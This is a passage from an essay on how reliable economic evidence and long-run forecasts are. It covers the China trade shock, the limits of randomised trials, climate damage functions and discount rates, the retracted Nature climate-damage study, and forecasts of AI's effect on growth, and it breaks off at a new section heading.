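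Replications are better evidence than either model, and they fit the optimistic one rather poorly. Tyner and colleagues mostly used samples large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time. If at most 14 percent of the original results were false, far more than half should have replicated, unless the real effects were much smaller than published or varied from place to place. A single significant finding in economics probably has the right direction more often than not, but the estimated effect is probably too large.

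### From local comparisons to a national total

Even a perfectly reliable comparison may not be enough to answer a question about a whole country. The best-known example concerns Chinese imports, which grew from 0.6 percent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 percent in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell by a third.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas where people tend to both live and work. Zones that made toys or shoes faced much more new competition from China than zones that made things China did not export. But imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which helps American factories and hides the damage from Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues therefore used the growth of China's exports to other rich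 countries to predict the competition each zone faced. If China is also selling more toys to Germany and Japan, the cause is probably in China rather than in American demand.

"The China Syndrome" (2013) found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. The US commuting zones that later faced the most competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs unusually fast in the 1970s or 1980s, so the imports were probably not just a symptom of an older decline.

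The estimate depends heavily on the use of exports to other countries, and is only 0.17 points without it. Economists call such an outside source of variation an instrumental variable, and the method has a mixed reputation. In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes examined more than 21,000 tests in 25 journals and found that studies with instrumental variables showed the most signs of "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. Lang found little evidence of p-hacking in his own sample. P-hacking is an unlikely explanation here in any case, because the instrumental-variable estimate is six times its standard error, which passes even Lang's much stricter test.

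To get a national figure for 2000 to 2007, Autor and colleagues multiplied the local effect by the rise in imports per worker, which was $1,839. They counted only the 48 percent of the rise that they attributed to changes in China, and applied the result to an average working-age population of 186.5 million:

0.00596 × 1.84 × 0.48 × 186.5 million ≈ 0.98 million jobs.

That is about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment. They note that the calculation assumes Chinese imports changed the total number of manufacturing jobs, not just which zones had them.

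Data on zones can't test that assumption, for the same reason that comparing counties could not by itself give Mian and Sufi a national total. Autor and colleagues' comparison amounts to fitting an equation of the form

change in a zone's manufacturing jobs = *a* + *b* × (rise in import competition) + other local causes.

Comparing zones gives a good estimate of *b*. But China could also have changed *a*, which contains everything that affected all zones alike. For example, cheaper Chinese parts could have helped factories everywhere. The table shows how much this matters. Its first column is an invented nationwide effect, in percentage points of the working-age population.

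| China's effect on every zone alike | Manufacturing jobs lost nationally |
|---|---|
| −0.2 points | 1.4 million |
| None | 1.0 million |
| +0.2 points | 0.6 million |

All three rows fit the regional data equally well, because adding the same number to every zone leaves the differences between zones unchanged.

To fill the gap, an economist needs a model of how the zones affect each other. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) built one in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, with 38 countries, the 50 American states and 22 industries. Households in the model decide where to live and work, but face obstacles to moving. Caliendo and colleagues calculated how much Chinese productivity must have grown to produce the rise in imports that Autor and colleagues' method predicts. They then ran the model again without that growth and compared the results.

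In this model, China's growth cost the United States about 0.55 million manufacturing jobs in the long run, a little over half of Autor and colleagues' figure. Construction and services expanded because they could buy cheaper materials. Americans gained 0.2 percent in welfare on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of about 0.8 percent to a gain of 1 percent, depending on people's state and industry.

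The model's differences between regions are in line with those Autor and colleagues found, so the disagreement about the total comes from parts of the model that can't be checked against regional data. One is the assumption that everyone foresaw all the changes exactly. In the model, a furniture worker in 2000 knows how fast Chinese factories will improve and can start looking for another job early. The assumption probably makes the adjustment look easier than it was.

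The totals also changed between drafts. The 2015 draft of *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, by Caliendo and colleagues, estimated a loss of about 1 million jobs and a welfare gain of 6.7 percent in the long run and 0.2 percent in the short run. The 2016 draft, which DeLong quoted at the time, put the job loss at 0.8 million. A long-run gain of 6.7 percent would be enormous, while a gain of 0.2 percent is barely noticeable, though the two drafts may not define welfare in exactly the same way.

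Percentages can mislead here as well. The loss of 0.55 million jobs is 16 percent of the 3.4 million fall in manufacturing employment, but 36 percent of the part that a long-run trend doesn't explain. Equitable Growth (2025), an American think tank, attributes 1.5 to 2 million lost jobs between 2000 and 2007 to competition from China and calls this about a quarter of the decline, although a quarter of 3.4 million would be only 0.85 million.

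Economists therefore have strong evidence that Chinese competition hurt particular places, and much weaker evidence about how many jobs the whole country lost or whether Americans gained overall. But they can use the full model to study questions that they can't answer by comparing zones. For example, Caliendo and colleagues estimate that disability benefits increased manufacturing job losses by about 50,000, though this figure depends on the same assumptions as the rest of the model.

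### Taking a result to a new place

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright think people expect too much of randomised trials. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018), they argue that assigning people at random makes two groups alike on average over many trials, but not in any single one. If one of 100 borrowers in a trial of small business loans happens to build a company that earns her $100,000, she alone raises the borrowers' average income by $1,000.

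Deaton and Cartwright's larger objection is that a trial shows what worked for the people in it. To predict what will happen elsewhere, a government needs to know why the policy worked and whether the same conditions hold there. Neither rejects trials, but both want researchers to combine them with theory and other evidence instead of ranking them above everything else.

Class size shows how this can go wrong. California cut class sizes across the state from 1996, partly because of the results from Tennessee. It had to hire so many teachers at once that many of them lacked full qualifications, a problem that a trial in a limited number of schools would not reveal. Angrist, Lavy and two colleagues studied Israel's 40-pupil rule again in 2019, using data from 2002 to 2011, and this time found no effect of class size on test scores. Since the country and the rule were the same, the earlier result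 was either due to chance or true only of its time.

Defenders of trials accept that every estimate comes from a particular time and place. Angrist and Pischke propose running more studies in more places until a general pattern appears. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize with Angrist, adds that a reliable estimate for one group is better than an unreliable one for everybody.

Research on small loans to poor people shows how repeating a study can make its findings more reliable. Supporters had long claimed that such loans lifted families out of poverty. In 2015 researchers published randomised trials from six countries, including India, Mexico and Ethiopia. The loans helped some businesses grow, but none of the trials found that they transformed the average family's life. Because the trials agreed across such different countries, the result is much less likely to depend on local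 conditions.

Researchers can also design trials to capture effects on people who weren't directly involved. In a trial in rural Kenya, Dennis Egger and four colleagues studied a charity's gifts of about $1,000 to poor households. They randomly varied both which villages received money and how many did so in each area, so they could measure what happened to the neighbours. In 2022 they reported that each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50. But the money came from abroad rather than from Kenyan taxes, so a national programme could have quite different effects.

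Lang points out that most social programmes begin only once, so other researchers can reanalyse the data but can't observe the same programme starting again. Large financial crises are even harder to study with randomised trials, because nobody can assign them at random and they affect nearly everyone in a country. Some critics also worry that these trials draw economists towards questions small enough to test that way.

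The problem affects advice about preventing the next crisis. Suppose a regulator makes large banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money but exempts smaller ones. Comparing banks just above and just below the size limit would give a good estimate of how much the rule reduces the affected banks' lending relative to the others'. The comparison would probably overstate the fall in total lending, because some borrowers would switch to exempt banks. It could also hardly show whether the rule makes a crisis less likely, because a crisis would hit both groups of banks at once.

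## Projections of growth and climate damage over many decades

Governments need projections that reach many decades ahead, and these have to rely on history and models because nobody can run an experiment on the next 75 years. The US Social Security Administration, for example, projects several economic variables 75 years ahead (Lunsford and West 2024, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*). An error of 2 percentage points is fairly ordinary in a growth forecast for next year, but the same error every year for 75 years compounds into a large one. Over that period, income per person multiplies by about 2.1 if it grows by 1 percent a year (1.01⁷⁵) and by about 9.2 if it grows by 3 percent.

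### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In 1930 Keynes predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a hundred years later, which implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Matthews (2014), in *Why 3-hour workdays haven't happened yet*, credits him with getting this right, since American GDP per person had grown sixfold by then. Keynes may even have been a little cautious about the United States. Sixfold growth in 84 years is just under 2.2 percent a year, and at that pace GDP per person would be a little over eight times its 1930 level by 2030.

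Keynes also expected people to use their wealth to work less, perhaps 15 hours a week. The average working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 but then stopped falling, according to Government Executive's *Why Americans Work So Much Despite Economist John Maynard Keynes' Prediction* (2016). Had it kept falling at the same pace, it would still reach only 27 hours by 2030. The prediction looks somewhat better over a whole lifetime. Crafts calculates in *The 15-Hour Week* that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work rose by 60 percent in the decades after 1931.

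Economists have offered many explanations for why the 15-hour week Keynes predicted has not arrived. A review by the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists six from the economist Jörg Bibow, including that people compete for social position and that work has become more enjoyable. It would have been hard to choose between these in 1930, because no country had ever been as rich as he forecast. Keynes could base his income forecast on a long history of growth, but he had to guess what people would do with the money.

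His income forecast is also famous partly because it came true. In 1961 Paul Samuelson suggested in his textbook, the best-selling one in American universities, that Soviet national income might overtake that of the United States between 1984 and 1997, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

### Testing long-run forecasts

To score long-run forecasts properly, someone would have to collect many old ones and wait for the results. The longest forecasts that private forecasters regularly publish look six to ten years ahead. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* examines these for 38 economies between 1998 and 2018 and finds that forecasters steadily lowered them after the 2008 crisis. This suggests that they were slow to accept that growth had changed, much as they are slow to accept a recession.

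Because old forecasts are scarce, Lunsford and West tested forecasting methods instead of forecasters. They collected about 150 years of data on 10 variables, such as growth and inflation, in up to 18 rich countries. They applied six simple statistical models to the first 48 years and calculated from each a range that should contain a variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years 68 percent of the time. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the test until the data ran out.

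The better models predicted growth and similar variables reasonably well 10 and 25 years ahead. One of the best predicts each variable from its own previous value, and half of its success rates at 25 years were between 53 and 78 percent. No model gave reliable ranges 50 years ahead.

The result for 50 years is based on little evidence. The test includes 53 forecasts of 50-year growth for each country, but their periods overlap heavily. Only two 50-year periods fit between 1919 and 2020 without overlapping, and the earlier one includes the Depression and a world war.

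### Growth over the next century

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, made probability forecasts for an even longer period. They used data on income per person in 113 countries, going back to 1900 where possible. Their method first removes movements shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions, which reduces 118 annual figures for a country to 17 numbers that describe its slow changes. It then splits each country's income into two parts:

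log income = path common to all countries + the country's own gap from that path.

The common path can speed up or slow down for decades. The gaps tend to close, but they typically take between 78 and 502 years to shrink by half. Müller and colleagues estimated how the common path and the gaps had behaved, then simulated the next hundred years many times.

Müller and colleagues' median forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0 percent a year, with a two-in-three chance that growth will be between 1.1 and 3.0 percent. After a century, people would be three times as rich at the bottom of that range and 19 times as rich at the top. Their 2022 article, published after they had refined the model, also describes the uncertainty over 100 years as "very wide".

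To check their method, they made forecasts as if it were 1977, 1987 and 1997, each covering the following 20 to 40 years. The forecasts from the two later dates held up fairly well. Those from 1977 were too optimistic, since about half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range relative to the common path.

The width of the range also depends partly on judgement, because it is sensitive to how far the common growth rate can drift. The data provide almost no help in estimating that drift, so the estimate stays close to what Müller and colleagues initially assumed. The model also makes no special allowance for a change without precedent in the twentieth century, such as the much faster growth that some people expect from AI.

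In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared a survey of growth experts with an earlier statistical method by Müller and Watson. Their main estimate was median growth of 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That implies about a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.0 and 3.2 percent, which would make people between 2.4 and 17 times as rich by 2100. The similarity to the later forecast offers limited reassurance, because the statistical methods are related and the experts knew the same history.

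### From warming to lost output

Climate damage is harder to project than growth because economists have to forecast both the economy and its response to temperatures it has never experienced. Past damage is only a limited guide. Extreme weather cost the European Union about €822 billion between 1980 and 2024, according to the German press briefing *Die Kosten des Klimawandels* (Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne, 2026). But some of those storms and droughts would have happened anyway, so estimating the cost of climate change requires a comparison with a hypothetical world without it.

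Economists summarise the harm in a damage function, an equation that gives the share of output lost at each level of warming. The most widely used one belongs to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that Nordhaus first built around 1990. In the version by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, it is approximately

loss as a percentage of output = 0.344 × (warming in °C)².

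Warming of 3°C therefore reduces output by 3.1 percent, and 4.5°C reduces it by 7.0 percent. Because damage rises faster than temperature, uncertainty about warming increases the expected loss. If warming is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the expected loss is (1.4 + 5.5)/2 ≈ 3.4 percent, more than the loss from 3°C for certain.

Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points, such as melting ice sheets. Barrage and Nordhaus added the other 0.5 points by judgement, because the published studies generally leave out extreme weather, the loss of species and social unrest. The coefficient of 0.344 is almost twice the one in the 2016 version of DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the equation is not suited to warming above 4°C and has no threshold beyond which damage jumps.

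A loss of 3 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about growth. If income per person grows by 2 percent a year for 75 years, it reaches 4.4 times its starting level, and a 3.1 percent loss would reduce that to 4.3 times. But a world average can hide severe damage in poor countries, and some estimates of the average loss are much higher.

### What a future dollar is worth today

Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will happen decades from now, while the cost of avoiding it comes immediately. To compare them, economists convert future harm into today's money with a discount rate. For $1,000 of harm in 100 years, the calculation is

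1,000 / 1.015¹⁰⁰ ≈ $226 at 1.5 percent a year, and 1,000 / 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $8 at 5 percent.

A government using the higher rate would not spend $10 today to prevent the harm, while one using the lower rate would spend $200.

One common way to choose the rate is the equation

discount rate = ρ + φ × growth of consumption per person.

The ρ discounts future people's wellbeing simply because they live later. The φ reflects that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and future people will probably be richer. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, an economist who sets ρ at 1 percent and φ at 1.5 gets a discount rate of 4 percent. Another economist, who sets ρ at zero because she thinks it wrong to count future people for less, and sets φ at 1, gets 2 percent.

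Whether ρ should be zero is a moral question that data cannot settle. Still, experts agree more than one might expect about the social discount rate. In a survey by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, more than three-quarters of them found a rate of 2 percent acceptable.

Uncertainty about the discount rate makes distant harm count for more. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1.5 or 5 percent, the $1,000 is worth $117 today, the average of $226 and $8. A single rate of about 2.2 percent gives the same value, and that rate is well below 3.25 percent, the average of the two. Barrage and Nordhaus make a similar adjustment for uncertain growth, so their rate starts at about 4.5 percent and declines over time.

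### Three percent or half of output

Estimates of the damage function differ widely. At 3°C of warming, DICE implies a loss of about 3 percent, but another recent study implies that world output in 2100 would be about half what it would be without further warming. Auffhammer and colleagues list several causes of such differences, including whether a study covers only average temperatures or also extremes.

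A particularly important question is whether a hot year lowers output for a while or reduces growth permanently. Suppose warming costs half a percent. If this is a one-time drop in the level of output, the economy is still half a percent smaller after 75 years. If warming instead lowers the growth rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, the economy ends up

1 − (1.015/1.02)⁷⁵ ≈ 31 percent

smaller. In the year after a hot summer, the two cases look the same.

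Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, tested how much such choices matter. They estimated 800 plausible versions of the relation between temperature and output, and checked how well each predicted data they had not used to estimate it. Many versions did about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect. Among the best models that let temperature affect growth, estimates for 2100 ranged from a loss of 84 percent of GDP to a gain of 359 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *On the GDP-Temperature relationship and its relevance for climate damages* (2021). Models in which temperature affects only the level of output gave a much narrower range, centred on losses of 1 to 3 percent.

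Newell and colleagues found that output tended to recover in the years after a hot one, which is some evidence for the models with the narrower range. They also found clear effects on poor countries and on farming, but not on rich countries. These results make the most extreme figures less plausible, but they don't prove that the damage will be small. Past hot years were temporary, and a permanently hotter climate may have effects that one hot year does not.

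The estimate of a loss of about half comes from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024). Earlier studies, which put the loss at 1 to 3 percent of GDP per degree, compared countries that had unusually hot and cool years. Bilal and Känzig argue that these studies should have used global temperature instead. Comparing countries misses any effect that warming has on all of them at once, just as comparing American commuting zones misses any effect that Chinese imports have on all zones. Bilal and Känzig used natural swings in global temperature, which go along with more extreme weather, and found that 1°C of warming reduces world GDP by over 20 percent in the long run. At 20 percent per degree, 3°C of warming would leave 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent of GDP.

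Their method fixes one problem but makes another worse. All countries share the same global temperature, so sixty years of data contain only sixty values of it, however many countries are in the study. If a few warm years coincided with oil shocks or financial crises, the researchers have very little data with which to separate the effects. Natural swings are also only a fraction of a degree, so a projection for 3°C goes far beyond them. The estimate also rose a lot from the 12 percent loss per degree in an earlier draft, though part of the increase may be because the newer figure is for the long run. The Quarterly Journal of Economics, a leading journal, published the paper in 2026, so economists clearly take it seriously, but the 20 percent figure would need support from different data before a government should rely on it.

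Smaller choices also affect the projections, most of which assume that every season warms by the same amount. In *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner calculated that using the warming projected for each season raises the estimated damage to growth at mid-century by about 16 percent.

### How Uzbekistan changed the world total

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. Using data on regions within countries and on daily weather, they estimated that income would be 19 percent lower by the middle of the century than without further climate change. Many newspapers reported this loss as $38 trillion a year. The paper estimated a loss of 62 percent for 2100 if emissions were high.

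Three other researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, repeated the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. Removing almost any one of them made little difference. But without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss fell from 19 to 6 percent for 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent for 2100, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. The study's data wrongly showed Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90 percent in 2000.

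One small country could have this effect because the usual statistical methods fit an equation by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. If growth in most regions is within about 5 points of normal, a fall of 90 percent is 18 times as large, and its square is 324 times as large. A few absurd values can therefore shift the equation even among thousands of sensible ones.

PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which someone had converted at the wrong exchange rate before joining them to later figures from a different source. Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data in August 2025. They also removed growth figures that spanned two sources and added a term for trends unrelated to climate. Their new mid-century estimate was 17 percent, and the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. PIK's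 *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the damage at about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times.

Kotz and his colleagues took the small change from 19 to 17 percent to mean that their main conclusions held. But they had changed the data and the method together, so the small change doesn't show that the data error was harmless. Hsiang objected that researchers shouldn't change the setup of an experiment to get the answer they want. That seems a bit harsh, since some of the changes answered the critics' points, and the new estimate depends much less on Uzbekistan. Still, someone with no stake in the first estimate needs to test the result.

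In a separate critique, Christof Schötz argued that the results were statistically insignificant once links between regions were properly accounted for. Regions in the same economy often boom and slump together, so they provide fewer independent observations than the same number of unrelated regions would. The revised version allows for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart, but Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that it still leaves out many strong links over longer distances.

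The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, agreeing that the changes were too large for a correction, and said they would submit a new version for review. By then, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had based its new climate scenarios on the study. The episode is encouraging in some ways, because the researchers had shared data that outsiders could check. But the checks came after publication, even though one of the journal's reviewers had found the size of the results hard to believe.

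### False precision and the case for acting anyway

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that models such as DICE are close to useless for judging policy. In his view, modellers choose the discount rate arbitrarily, have no real basis for their damage functions, and can say nothing about the most important factor, the chance of a catastrophe. He argued that their seemingly precise results give a false impression of knowledge.

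He mainly criticizes the "social cost of carbon", the total future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, converted into today's money. Governments use it to decide how strict to make environmental rules. The table shows how much it varies.

| Estimate | Social cost of a tonne emitted around 2020 |
|---|---|
| DICE, 5% discount rate | $32 |
| DICE, main estimate | $66 |
| DICE, with three times the damage | $124 |
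| DICE, 2% discount rate | $176 |
| Rennert and colleagues, 2% discount rate | $185 |
| DICE, 1% discount rate | $485 |
| Bilal and Känzig | over $1,200 |

The $185 figure is from *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022), which gives a range of $44 to $413. The figure was more than three times the $51 that the US government was using at the time.

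Modellers have several answers to Pindyck. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that damages are among the hardest problems in the field, but say that a simple, inexact model can still show clearly what a society gives up today for a later benefit. They also point out that recent models give similar estimates of the social cost of carbon when they use the same discount rate. Other work studies the models' uncertainty directly. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, compares several models and calculates probability ranges for temperature, damage and the social cost of carbon.

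These answers only partly meet the objection. Models can agree because they rely on the same damage studies, and a probability range covers only the possibilities modellers thought to include. The range of $44 to $413, for example, excludes Bilal and Känzig's estimate. Pindyck seems right that nobody should treat $66 or $185 as a measurement.

However, governments can use a very uncertain number if every reasonable value supports the same decision. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policies around the world amount to an average price of about $6 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The lowest figure in the table is five times as high. A government that can't decide between $32 and $1,200 can still conclude that $6 is too low. Pindyck himself supports taxing carbon. To conclude otherwise, one would have to believe that warming does almost no harm. Some of Newell and colleagues' models do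 allow for that, but GDP leaves out much of the harm, including most of the loss from early deaths and extinct species.

In DICE, missing the ideal policy also costs fairly little. The policy with the highest net benefit limits warming to 2.6°C in 2100 and is worth $120 trillion more than current policies. A 2°C limit is worth $107 trillion more than current policies, and an extended version of the Paris Agreement $85 trillion more. All three estimates assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which is very optimistic.

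The estimates are much less useful for deciding how far to limit warming. Under DICE's main assumptions, the 2°C limit is stricter than the best policy, but it passes the model's cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 percent or the damage is three times as large. The choice between 2°C and 2.6°C therefore depends on a moral question about future generations and a factual one about damage, and economists can't yet estimate the damage with any precision.

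## Forecasts of the economic effects of AI

Some of economists' forecasts about AI can be checked in 2030, while most climate projections can't be checked for decades. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent. An economy that grows by 30 percent a year is almost 14 times as large after ten years.

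### What economists expect

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took about eight hours on average to complete the survey.

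Participants first gave unconditional forecasts for the American economy, then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as people are now. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

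The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expected almost no change from the previous five years, when growth averaged 2.4 percent. Their forecast of 2.5 percent for 2025–29 was still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Growth of 3.5 percent would be high, but the United States has exceeded it over a whole decade before, most recently in 1992–2001, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

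The economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These are good reasons for a modest forecast for 2030. They are weaker for the late 2040s, when AI in the rapid scenario would have been able to do most human work for more than fifteen years. (A burst of growth in the 2030s would not show up in the table, because the survey asked only about the two periods.)

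The economists were also much less certain than the medians suggest. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80 percent range for annual growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent. In the same scenario, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

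Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, and just two of the economists in the final sample came from the group of especially well-known economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them. An and colleagues also found forecasts close to the recent average about eighteen months before recessions, when forecasters had little idea what was coming. The agreement on 2.5 percent is therefore not strong evidence that growth will be 2.5 percent.

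AI has improved quickly since the survey closed. The economists Moll and Imas wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026) that the explosion in capabilities technologists had predicted was already happening, and linked to OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, as evidence. Many participants would probably now give the rapid scenario a probability above 14 percent, but their growth forecasts might not change much. A separate expert panel in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely than the survey participants did, yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

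### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, published one of the lowest well-known estimates in 2024. He expected AI to raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by about 0.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

He reached it by multiplying three numbers. Price of Thinking, a website on the economics of AI, gives the first two: AI could affect roughly a fifth of American work tasks, and firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon. His total then implies that AI cuts the cost of each automated task by about 14 percent:

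0.20 × 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.007, or 0.7 percent.

The logic is sound for small changes. If the tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs become 14 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output at 0.7 percent lower cost. The next table shows the results for larger, hypothetical inputs.

| Tasks AI can affect | Share of these that firms automate within ten years | Cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
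|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 7.5% |

The last row adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reached the same figure in 2024 after questioning some of Acemoglu's inputs.

The first input has changed most clearly, because AI can help with many more tasks than it could in 2024. The evidence on the second is mixed. In August 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there was not much evidence of wide adoption outside programming, and that employment in customer service had barely moved. He also said AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting", which reduces the saving on each task. Acemoglu could therefore be roughly right about AI's effect on productivity by 2034 even if he is wrong about what it can do.

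A more serious limit of the method itself is that it estimates only a one-time gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. If AI also speeds up research, each year's discoveries can lead to more the next year, and multiplying three numbers can't account for that.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both research and the production of goods. Growth in their model speeds up, but slowly, because the tasks that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest.

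Suppose it takes an architect one month to design a house and builders nine months to build it. Software that designs houses instantly shortens the project by only a tenth. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining steps "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

*s* is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If σ is zero, no substitution is possible, and if it is 1 or above, no task is essential. The table gives the formula's results for software, which is about 2 percent of GDP, and for all mental work that people could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti estimate at a third of GDP.

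| σ | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes the gain from mental work a little under a fifth. In support, they note that a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, as one would expect if computing power can't easily replace other things. But this evidence comes from computers that could do only a narrow range of tasks. Economists can't be sure that σ will stay the same once AI can do most of the tasks that people do, which is a typical problem of structural change.

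The full model adds a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two different speeds.

| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement, compared with workers' | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
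| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | about 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | depends on whether some tasks always need people | infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must stop describing an economy at some point before income becomes infinite. In the slower version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been if growth had continued at its old rate.

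To see why the results are so sensitive, it helps to look at the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If there is always some work left for people, but a share of it that shrinks towards zero, growth settles in the long run at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ).

With population growing by 1 percent a year, this gives growth of 1 percent if Φ is 0.5, 4 percent if it is 0.8, and 19 percent if it is 0.95. If Φ is 1 or above, growth never settles at a steady rate and eventually explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the slower version and about 2.06 in the faster one, so the historical data put the economy very close to the threshold between steady and explosive growth.

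A small error in the data could move Φ from below 1 to above it. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as (0.5 + 1.43*x*) / 3, where *x* is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is 0.98 at their figure of 1.7 percent and 1.02 at 1.8 percent. Nobody can measure automation that precisely. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they mark their numbers as preliminary.

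In the slower version, whether machines can eventually do every task makes little difference over the coming decades, because the economy takes so long to approach its long-run growth rate. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve, whereas it explodes if machines eventually do them all. Yet the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. It matters more to a government planning for 2040 whether machines in general will start improving as fast as computers have.

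The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) thinks even the faster version is too slow. The blogger expects automation to happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post gives their fastest case as 13 percent by 2040, but their March 2026 version has nearly 10 percent, so the number seems to have changed within a few months.

In a related essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its dangers. Growth speeds up only once machines can do the vast majority of tasks, but someone who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

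### The case for growth of 20 percent or more

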